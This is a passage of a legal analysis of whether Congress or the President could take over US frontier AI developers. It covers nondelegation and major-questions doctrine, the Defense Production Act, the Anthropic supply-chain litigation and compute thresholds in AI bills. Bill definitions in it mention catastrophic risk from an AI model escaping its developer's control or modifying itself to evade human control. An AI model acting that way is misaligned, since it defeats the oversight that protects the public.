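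The model also has limits. Subscription data can show whether most households have a service, whereas "substantial help" calls for expert judgment. The FCC was also only collecting and spending money, and under *Whitman* a power to take over companies needs more guidance. Kagan left open whether Congress could let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers under two provisions that the challengers had not singled out. Gorsuch pointed out that the main criteria do not apply to those services, and he took her silence as a sign of doubt. The decision therefore supports an evolving definition only if its criteria are fixed.

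The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a House discussion draft dated June 2, has a more cautious design. It puts the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the text and has a federal official recommend updates to Congress each year. This avoids delegating the definition, but Congress would have to pass a new law each time the definition needed to change. After *Consumers' Research*, the Constitution does not seem to require so much caution.

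### Gorsuch's dissent

Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined Gorsuch, who set aside the three categories he had proposed in *Gundy* and argued that the phone charge failed even the ordinary test. He wrote that taxation is one of the government's greatest powers and that, as far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency tax people domestically unless Congress had set the rate.

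Gorsuch and Kagan also disagreed about how much the program had grown. Gorsuch started from 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan started from 1999, because some of the programs were just starting in 1998, and found an increase from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Neither figure is strong evidence about delegation, since an agency can follow clear criteria and still spend more.

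Gorsuch's best argument was that even a $5 trillion cap would make Congress more accountable, because every member would have to explain the cap to voters. A specific limit in a takeover law would do the same. Members who voted to let the President run an AI company for up to five years would have to defend that decision. If they voted instead for whatever is "necessary for the national security," they could later blame the President.

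He also warned against borrowing phrases from other fields. Utility regulators can apply "just and reasonable" to a monopoly's rates because the phrase has a long history there, but it may mean almost nothing elsewhere. He quoted the remark about "uncharted fields" from *Fahey*. That remark would help a developer object to a law that borrowed "unsafe" from banking.

Kagan and Gorsuch agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates a broader power. Gorsuch wrote that Congress can leave the design of a tax stamp largely to an agency, but must be much more specific before it lets an agency regulate a whole industry. So all nine justices accept the principle, though they disagree about how strictly to enforce it.

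The votes suggest that the Court is not close to enforcing a stricter test. Chief Justice John Roberts had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, but this time he joined Kagan, as did Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. *Notice & Comment* suggests that the movement for a stricter test lost support because nobody has produced a workable replacement and because the Court now has other ways to restrain agencies. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they can apply the major questions doctrine.

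Gorsuch objected that no rule of interpretation helps when Congress gives away its power in clear words. A carefully worded takeover statute would present that case, and courts would then find it hard to avoid the delegation question.

### When a private body does the work

The Universal Service Administrative Company, a nonprofit owned by an association of phone companies, runs the fund day to day. Each quarter it estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the revenue forecasts that phone companies send in. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had handed this nonprofit the power to decide what everyone pays.

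The argument relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the government from giving private people unsupervised governmental power. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and the miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people who received the power often had interests opposed to those of the smaller firms they would govern.

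Congress tried again, and the Court upheld the new scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). This time boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The boards worked under the commission's authority, so the commission set the prices.

Kagan put the phone fund in the second category. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and writes the rules it must apply. If a rule is unclear, the company has to ask the FCC what it means. The FCC reviews the company's estimates, revises them if necessary, and sets the rate itself.

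The challengers replied that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. Kagan answered that it does not matter how often the agency disagrees, provided the private body's recommendation cannot take effect without the agency's approval. (Former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the company shares its figures informally beforehand, which might explain why open disagreement was rare.) This rule is generous, because an official can satisfy it by approving every recommendation without reading any of them.

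The Fifth Circuit had held that the discretion Congress gave the FCC, combined with the discretion the FCC gave the company, was unconstitutional. It did not decide whether either grant was unconstitutional alone. It relied on a 2010 case in which two layers of legal protection kept the President from freely removing an officer. Kagan explained that both layers had weakened the President's control. The two complaints here concern different problems, an agency making laws and a private body governing. If neither is happening, combining the complaints does not create a violation.

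Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as a separate rule, because she found no basis for it in the Constitution's text. No other justice joined her concurrence, and lower courts continue to apply the doctrine.

### The horseracing split

Three days after the decision, the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider several horseracing cases in light of it. The cases concern the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that proposes national rules on doping and racetrack safety to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and helps enforce them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts then reached opposite results on enforcement.

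The Fifth Circuit again found a violation. The Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue without first asking the FTC. A penalty normally takes effect at once unless an administrative judge or the FTC suspends it. The FTC can reverse the penalty later, but the court reasoned that a trainer may have settled by then to avoid something worse.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the arrangement. It thought later review by an administrative judge, and possibly by the FTC, kept the Authority subordinate. The FTC could also require the Authority by rule to ask permission before enforcing anything. The challengers had attacked the whole statute, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully, which is hard to prove.

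Parties in both cases, including the federal government, asked the Supreme Court to review them, and their petitions were still pending on September 8, 2026. The Fifth Circuit's view fits Kagan's reasoning better, at least for penalties that take effect immediately, because she stressed that nothing happened without the agency's approval. Congress can avoid the dispute in an AI law by requiring an official to approve any private decision before it takes effect.

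The government has continued to win cases about ordinary delegations to federal officials, as in the Ninth Circuit's January 2026 decision on the fees that fund the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

### AI auditors who advise and auditors who decide

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would create a system of private auditors called independent verification organizations, licensed by the director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A developer would have to hire one if it had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. The auditor would check whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. They would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe. The draft defines that risk by scale, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people,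 and by cause, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

These auditors mostly give advice. They send the director a report and recommend fixes, and the developer has to describe what steps, "if any," it has taken in response. The draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, refusing it access, or failing to keep records or file an honest report. It does not list ignoring a recommendation among those violations. If a developer's violation creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the matter to the Attorney General within seven days, but only the Attorney General or a state attorney general can sue.

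The draft also addresses the concern about self-interest in *Carter Coal*. An auditor must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a license, and the director can revoke the license. The phone fund's administrator has no such independence, since people from the phone industry and from groups that receive the fund's money dominate its board.

Two provisions are less secure. The first requires a developer to give its auditor timely access to records, staff and systems on request, and a refusal can lead to a penalty even though no official approved the request. The Fifth Circuit treated investigation as an executive power that the horseracing body could not exercise unsupervised. A court would probably still accept the access rule, because the developer chooses its auditor and only the government can seek the penalty. The second provision requires license applicants to propose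 a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action. If the director's regulations made those prescriptions binding, the auditors would decide what a developer must do.

Suppose an auditor reports that a model helps its users make nerve agents. If the Secretary of Commerce must sign an order before anyone has to stop the model, the auditor has only given advice, even if the Secretary signs every order. If the developer must shut the model down as soon as the auditor issues a failing report, the auditor, a private firm, has made the decision.

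A law might also let the report take effect after two weeks unless the Secretary objects. Kagan's opinion does not support a law under which an official's silence is the only approval. In the phone scheme, the FCC's rate also becomes final if the agency does nothing for 14 days, but the FCC reviews the estimates and issues the rate before those days begin.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

Some people want to give a private body more power than that. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a Delaware nonprofit that oversees securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) names Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as supporters of an AI version. In the version Morgan describes, AI developers would have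 to join and fund the body. Its rules would have the force of law, and it would enforce them itself, subject to appeal to a federal agency and then a court.

Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that both this body and FINRA violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires anyone who holds a continuing office and exercises significant federal authority to be appointed in a prescribed way, usually by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, and FINRA's officials are not. The foundation had recently made the same argument in a brief against FINRA, so Morgan is presenting one side of an ongoing dispute, but the argument is a serious one.

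The private delegation problem is separate and depends on what the body does. If the body only proposed rules and a federal agency had to approve them, *Sunshine Anthracite* would protect that part of the scheme. If the body enforced the rules itself, the scheme would face the same legal disagreement as horseracing regulation. If the largest developers controlled the body, smaller rivals could argue that Congress had repeated the kind of delegation struck down in *Carter Coal*.

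Congress could not escape these problems by choosing a label, because courts decide for themselves whether a body is private, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The Supreme Court has treated Amtrak as part of the government, despite a statute to the contrary, because the government created it, controlled its board and set its goals. If a court treated an AI regulator the same way, the intelligible principle test would apply instead of the private nondelegation doctrine, and the Appointments Clause would remain an obstacle.

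### The specimen clause under the current test

The specimen states a general policy, since it allows a takeover only if the President deems it "necessary for the national security." National security is not obviously vaguer than public health, which the Court accepted in *Whitman*.

Kagan's opinion gives the government a new argument about boundaries. She relied on a dictionary that defines "sufficient" as adequate or necessary, and she read the word as an upper limit. The government could argue that if "sufficient" limits the FCC, "necessary" limits the President, who may do no more to a developer than national security requires.

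The difficulty is her follow-up question about what the money was for. Congress had answered it for the phone fund by listing recipients and conditions, but the specimen contains no such list. A President might think it necessary to stop one dangerous model, to secure AI for the armed forces, or to keep American companies ahead of China's. These purposes could justify control for different lengths of time, from perhaps an afternoon to stop a model to decades of running the industry to stay ahead of China.

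A court or the public also could not easily check whether the President had obeyed the law. If the FCC collects too much, it breaks the law whatever its commissioners believe. Under the specimen, the condition is the President's belief, so a judge could ask little more than whether he sincerely held it. Replacing "deems" with "finds, on the basis of a written report" would help a little, but the judge would still need to know what the report had to show.

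The clause is weakest on the requirement that greater powers come with more guidance. Running a company is a far greater power than charging it a fee, and because the clause covers "any developer," the President could use it on the whole industry at once. Yet it gives much less guidance than the phone statute. The government would answer that national security delegations should be treated differently, as Kavanaugh argued in a concurrence, and could add that the Court has almost always upheld delegations. That record is a good reason not to be confident that a developer would win.

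Even so, the developer has the better argument under the test as Kagan applied it. She upheld the phone charge by treating a list of factors in the statute as strict conditions. The specimen has no such list, so a judge could not uphold it the same way without writing one.

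## Learning Resources v. Trump (2026): why general words may not be enough

A court first decides whether Congress delegated a power, then whether it could. The major questions doctrine helps an AI developer at the first step, because judges who apply it require clear authorization for a power as large as taking over a company, and general words that might cover that power are not enough.

*Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision, matters for AI because a President who wanted to take over a developer in the near future would have to rely on general words in an older law.

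### Power plants and student loans

The Court first relied on the major questions doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to base emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." In 2015 the agency set limits that assumed utilities would shift production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court accepted that a dictionary definition of "system" could cover such a shift, but held that Congress would have used clearer words if it had meant to let an agency move the whole country away from coal.

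*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a law that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" rules on student aid during a national emergency. The Secretary cited the COVID-19 pandemic and tried to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The government argued that courts should read an emergency law broadly because such laws are meant to let officials respond to unforeseen events. The Court disagreed and blocked the plan.

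Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Nebraska* and wrote separately to explain why she considers the doctrine part of ordinary reading. In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Although the children had fun, few people would think the parent had authorized the trip. Listeners expect clearer words, or some other clue, before they conclude that someone acting for another person may do something so big. Tickets left on the counter or a generous budget for the weekend would be such a clue.

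Justice Neil Gorsuch thinks the doctrine is a stronger rule than that. In his *Learning Resources* concurrence, he argued that it protects Congress's lawmaking power and that courts should apply it even when the natural reading of a law favors the executive. Barrett replied that if the Constitution lets Congress grant a power, judges should not read the grant to mean less than it fairly says. Their disagreement would matter if a law never mentioned a takeover but its most natural reading allowed one.

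Gorsuch also cited old cases to show that the idea is not new, and two of them involved seizures. In one, Parliament had allowed an English company of knife makers to regulate its members, and the company's officials seized some forks they thought badly made. Lord Mansfield held in 1786 that taking a member's property was an "extraordinary power" that Parliament had to grant expressly. In the other, Lord Camden rejected a minister's warrant to seize a writer's papers in 1765, because the law behind a power should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant." These cases fit the takeover of a company better than a tariff. Barrett accepts that such cases can reveal a background convention, but not that they make it a strict rule.

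### "Regulate" and "importation"

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, once he has declared a national emergency. He may then "regulate," "direct and compel," "prohibit" or otherwise control various dealings, including "importation," in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.

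Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to put a duty of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Several small businesses and 12 states sued.

The government relied on two words, "regulate" and "importation," which are 16 words apart in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that these words did not include a power to tax. IEEPA's list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. The same clause of IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made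 the clause partly unconstitutional.

The government argued that a President who may ban imports must be able to take the milder step of imposing tariffs on them. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue. An AI developer could similarly argue that a law letting an official halt a dangerous model does not let the official run the company, even if the owners would lose less from a month of federal management than from a shutdown.

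### Emergencies and foreign affairs

The justices split three ways on the major questions doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result without it. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. The part of Roberts's opinion that applies the doctrine has the support of only a three-justice plurality, so it does not bind other courts.

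In that part, Roberts compared IEEPA with laws that plainly grant tariff powers. Those laws used words like "duty," and many set limits. One capped the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days, and others required an investigation and public hearings first. Under the government's reading of IEEPA, a President could escape these limits by declaring an emergency. Before Trump, no President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the law's nearly 50 years. The stakes were also enormous by the government's own account, as it cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.

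The government asked for an exception for emergency laws, as it had in *Nebraska*. Roberts refused, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Congress can end one only by passing a law, which the President can veto.

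Roberts also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, but on a narrower ground. He agreed that the President has some foreign affairs powers of his own and that Congress often wants to give him flexibility in that field. But the government had conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so that power had to come from Congress. Roberts did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs. Gorsuch said it might apply with less force where the powers of Congress and the President overlap, as they do over the armed forces.

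After *Youngstown*, taking over a company looks more like imposing a tariff, which requires authority from Congress, than like moving troops, which a President can order as commander in chief. A President could say that he wanted a developer's models for the armed forces, but Truman made much the same argument for seizing the steel mills, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

### Kagan's ordinary reading

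Kagan thought no special rule was needed to strike down the tariffs. She counted nine verbs and 11 kinds of transaction in IEEPA's main clause, which combine into 99 possible actions. Ninety-eight of them do not raise revenue, so a tariff would be "the odd man out." She also relied on "common sense" about how Congress normally delegates, and Congress had never given a President unlimited tariff power.

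Gorsuch replied that Kagan's approach looked very much like the doctrine she had criticized. He pointed out that she and Sotomayor had read general words broadly in earlier cases. They thought, for instance, that a law allowing regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease authorized a nationwide halt to evictions. Kagan answered that ordinary reading sometimes favors the executive and sometimes doesn't, because statutes differ. Her answer is fair, but it makes her vote on an AI statute harder to predict.

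Jackson would also look at congressional committee reports on a bill. The 1977 reports described IEEPA as a power to control or freeze foreign property. She noted that a 1941 amendment to an earlier law had let the government take ownership of foreign property, and that Congress left this language out of IEEPA.

That omission would hurt a President who tried to use IEEPA to take over an AI developer. He might argue that foreign shareholders have an "interest" in the company's property and that IEEPA lets him "direct" its use. But Congress knew how to authorize the government to take property, and in 1977 it chose not to. (In 2001 it added a power to confiscate the property of foreigners involved in attacks on the United States, which would not reach an American company.)

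### Kavanaugh's case for reading the law broadly

Kavanaugh accepts the major questions doctrine and agreed that the tariffs were significant enough that Trump needed clear authorization, but he thought IEEPA gave it. He reasoned that "regulate" ordinarily means to control something or adjust it by rule, and that a tariff is one way to do that to imports. He also relied on history. In 1971 President Richard Nixon put a 10 percent charge on many imports, and when importers sued, the government defended it under an earlier law with the same words. A specialized appeals court upheld the charge in 1975, two years before Congress used those words again in IEEPA.

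Roberts replied that one limited lower-court ruling had not settled what the words meant. The Nixon episode shows that lawyers in 1977 could read "regulate" to include a tariff. It is weaker evidence that Congress meant to allow tariffs of any size for any length of time, because Nixon's tariff lasted less than five months and stayed within rates that Congress had authorized.

Kavanaugh's other argument matters more for AI. In his 2025 concurrence in *Consumers' Research*, he wrote that Congress usually means to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility" in national security and foreign policy, and that it spells out limits when it wants them. He concluded that the major questions doctrine should not apply in those fields, and he took the same view of IEEPA in the tariff case. If he is right, a court should read general words in a national security statute at face value, and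 the developer would have to find a limit in the text.

Gorsuch objected that an exception based on a law's purpose would have almost no limit. Climate change and the pandemic were global problems, yet the Court had applied the major questions doctrine to both. AI would fit the exception even more easily, because nearly every argument for controlling a developer involves China or weapons. The exception would then cover the takeovers for which the President is most likely to stretch an old law.

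### The Defense Production Act

The old law a President would most likely use is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 and has to renew periodically. It lets the President require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he deems necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Data centers are facilities, so this wording might seem to let him take control of one.

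Presidents have already tried to apply the Act to AI. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used it to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026, according to press reports, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. His department instead designated the company a supply-chain risk.

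The Act supports some of these uses much better than others. It expressly lets the President require reports, so Biden's order had a fairly direct basis in the text, although critics doubted that Congress had meant reports of this kind. An order that Anthropic serve the Pentagon before its other customers would also be close to what the text authorizes.

An order to supply Claude without its usual restrictions would be more doubtful. The government could say it was ordering a service Anthropic already sells. Anthropic could reply that it has never sold an unrestricted version, and Commerce Department rules under the Act let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. If the government won, it could use a purchasing law to decide how a company designs and trains its models.

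A takeover would go further still, because "allocate" naturally means deciding who gets to use something, and a President who replaces a company's managers does much more than that. The Act's history also counts against him. The 1950 version had a separate part that let the government requisition property, and Congress let that part expire in 1953. A court that followed Roberts would probably conclude that Congress names this power when it wants to grant it. The government's best reply would be that the Act, unlike IEEPA, uses the word "deem" and deals directly with national defense.

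### The supply-chain ruling

The designation of Anthropic shows how courts may read a national security law when the government is in a dispute with an AI company. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions. The department then designated Anthropic twice, under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

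One of those statutes, from 2018, lets an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts to reduce a "supply chain risk." The head of the agency must first find in writing that barring the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The law defines the risk as the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its use.

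In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. Katsas concluded that the department had good reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed.

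The definition brings to mind a foreign agent tampering with equipment, but the majority applied it to an American company's restrictions on its own product. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" at the argument in May.

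A President defending a takeover could cite the ruling as proof that courts give the executive latitude in judging threats. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

Congress had expressly authorized agencies to exclude risky suppliers, so the Anthropic dispute was about whether the company met the definition of a risk. In Learning Resources, the Court ruled against Trump because Congress had not given him the power to impose the tariffs, and it did not decide whether his emergencies were real. A takeover under the Defense Production Act would have the same problem as the tariffs. The Anthropic dispute also differs from a takeover because the Pentagon was acting as a customer, and a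 company that loses a customer keeps its property and its managers.

The government did worse in court when it went beyond its own purchases and banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which covered that ban and the other designation, called the government's record "slim." The court ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech.

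The appeals ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

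### What would make a takeover a major question

The Court has no formula for identifying major questions, but a takeover of a frontier developer under an old statute would have most of the features that Roberts counted against the tariffs. No President has used the Defense Production Act or IEEPA to run an AI company. The largest developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, in the same range as the student debt at issue in *Nebraska*. Roberts also gave special weight to Congress's control of public money, the ground on which Justice Douglas rejected the steel seizure in *Youngstown*.

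A court would also consider how Congress has granted similar powers in the past. Roberts found that Congress had granted tariff powers explicitly and with limits, and Justice Frankfurter found the same pattern in the seizure laws he surveyed for *Youngstown*. Even the broad telephone resolution of 1918 expressly mentioned possession and control, and the power it granted ended with the war.

The size of the action also matters. Even under a vague statute, an order to keep one model offline for three days while engineers fix a security flaw might not raise a major question. An order putting federal managers in charge of every frontier developer indefinitely almost certainly would. Lawyers could only guess about orders between those extremes. A President might also start with a small order and extend it week by week, making it hard to say when the question became major.

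### What words would satisfy the justices

Roberts and Gorsuch would want the statute to name the power it grants. Gorsuch wrote that no particular wording is required, and that "tax on imported goods" would have authorized tariffs as well as the word "tariff" would. For a takeover, "take possession of and operate" or "appoint a conservator to manage" should be enough. "Regulate," "allocate" or "take appropriate measures" would probably fail.

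Justice Barrett might accept less explicit language. Suppose Congress passed a law on AI emergencies that used only the word "control" but set aside money to compensate owners and described how to return a company to them. She could read those provisions as evidence that Congress meant to authorize takeovers, since it would have little reason to write rules for returning a company unless it expected the government to take one.

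Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would read the words in context without demanding extra clarity. They would probably reject a takeover based on "allocate," because the word doesn't naturally describe running a company. But if a new AI law let the President take "all measures necessary to prevent an AI system from causing mass casualties," they might read it broadly, as Kagan and Sotomayor read the disease law, particularly if a committee report mentioned takeovers.

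Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might also accept that wording because it concerns national security, although Thomas would still object if Congress had delegated what he calls core legislative power. So a law written in general terms could win six votes on what it means even if Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against it. Relying on that result would be risky, because two groups that disagreed about the tariffs would have to agree about AI. Naming the power takes only a few words and would probably satisfy every justice on the question of what the law means.

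The specimen clause already does this by letting the President "take possession of, operate or direct" a developer. The first two powers are very clear, but "direct" is easier to challenge. A court might let the President use it to order safety tests but not to make a developer hand over its profits, reasoning that Congress would have named such an unusual power. The coverage definition could raise a similar problem if the President relied on "developer of advanced artificial intelligence" to seize a chip manufacturer.

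Even the word "deems" helps the government here. The Court had once let a President charge fees on imported oil under a law that allowed him to "adjust" imports, and Roberts had to explain why IEEPA was different. One reason was that the oil law let the President take such action "as he deems necessary," which Roberts called "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" that IEEPA lacked. The specimen has nearly the same language, which makes plain that Congress meant to grant a broad power. But that language also gives the President no standard to follow, which is the developer's main complaint under the nondelegation doctrine.

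Stronger wording alone can't solve that problem. If Congress wrote that the President "may nationalize any AI developer whenever he sees fit," the grant would be clear, but a court would have to decide whether the Constitution allows it. Limits help with both doctrines. A one-year time limit, a named danger and a fund to pay the owners would show that Congress had takeovers in mind. The time limit and the named danger would also be limits that a court could enforce against the President.

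## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: a computing threshold only Congress can change

A numerical limit is the easiest kind for a court to enforce, and several AI bills set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations used to train a system. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included this threshold in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), introduced on September 29, 2025. Their bill would require developers of very large systems to take part in federal testing. It would also have officials study whether the government should take over AI companies, though it would not authorize a takeover.

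### Testing, fines and "potential nationalization"

The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program for "advanced" AI systems. Every developer of such a system would have to take part and hand over, on request, the materials the program needs. These may include the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and releasing one for free download counts as deployment. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million per day, with no stated maximum.

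The bill sets no passing score for the tests. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the Secretary requests, so it could lawfully release a system that did very badly on them. The Secretary could not block a model because of its results.

That makes the bill's vaguer terms fairly harmless. Testers would collect data on "adverse AI incidents," which range from threats to critical infrastructure to "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. Those terms would be hard to defend as grounds for seizing a company, but here they only describe what to study. The power to demand weights is easier to challenge, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the developer's main asset. The Secretary may request only what is "necessary to carry out the program," but the bill does not limit what the department may do with its copy.

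The bill uses the word "nationalization" once, where it requires the program to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures," for use if artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise." The bill defines artificial superintelligence, roughly, as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might be able to change itself to escape their control. The Secretary must also send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

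The bill has no standard for deciding when superintelligence "seems likely." That hardly matters for delegation purposes, since the only consequence of such a finding is a set of proposals. Even if the Energy Department recommended nationalization, the President would have no more authority to carry it out than Truman had to seize the steel mills.

### Counting to 10<sup>26</sup>

The law firm Cravath (2026) explains that an operation is one basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. There are two common ways to estimate how many operations a training run used.

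One starts from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision often used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose a run gets 40 percent of that. A developer with 100,000 chips then gets:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second

At that speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The largest known data center, in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. On the same assumptions, it would pass the threshold in under two days.

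The other method estimates computing from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just over the threshold.

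S. 2938 doesn't spell out whether fine-tuning and other later training count toward its threshold. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model's initial training and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. California's frontier AI law counts both stages (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so the model would exceed that law's threshold. S. 2938 also defines "computing power" to include resources used to "deploy, and run" models, which fits badly with a threshold for training. A court would probably count all the training and exclude the computing used to run the model, but Congress could settle the point by adding one sentence.

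Developers rarely publish their computing totals, so outsiders have to estimate which models exceed the threshold. The first to do so in Epoch AI's dataset was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models over the threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one, and more than 200 by 2030. The largest training run of known size is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to an Epoch AI summary of findings. One guess, in the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, is that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly did too. By late 2026, then, the threshold probably covers the main models of all the leading American developers.

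### Easy to check, loosely tied to danger

If a developer denied exceeding the threshold, a judge could settle the dispute with ordinary evidence. The government could introduce records of chip purchases, power bills and training logs, and an expert could check the computing estimate based on the hardware against the one based on the model. Experts might disagree about whether a training run used its chips at 35 or 45 percent of capacity, but that would matter only for a system close to the threshold.

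The number is a much poorer guide to danger. Regulators use computation because more of it tends to produce more capable models. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4, despite its record amount of initial training data, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Training methods also improve, so a later developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations. And a training threshold does not count the computation a model uses while it works on a problem, which can make the same model considerably more capable.

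Nondelegation law doesn't require Congress to choose a good proxy for danger. Under the test in *Yakus*, the wartime price-control case, the statute must let a court tell whether the official obeyed it. A numerical threshold meets that test even if it covers harmless systems and misses dangerous ones. If the threshold is in the wrong place, Congress has made a policy mistake, and voters can tell that Congress is responsible.

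A precise coverage definition also can't make up for a missing trigger, as the hot oil case showed. If Congress replaced "advanced" in the specimen clause with "trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations," the President could still take any company above that threshold for whatever reason he considered sufficient.

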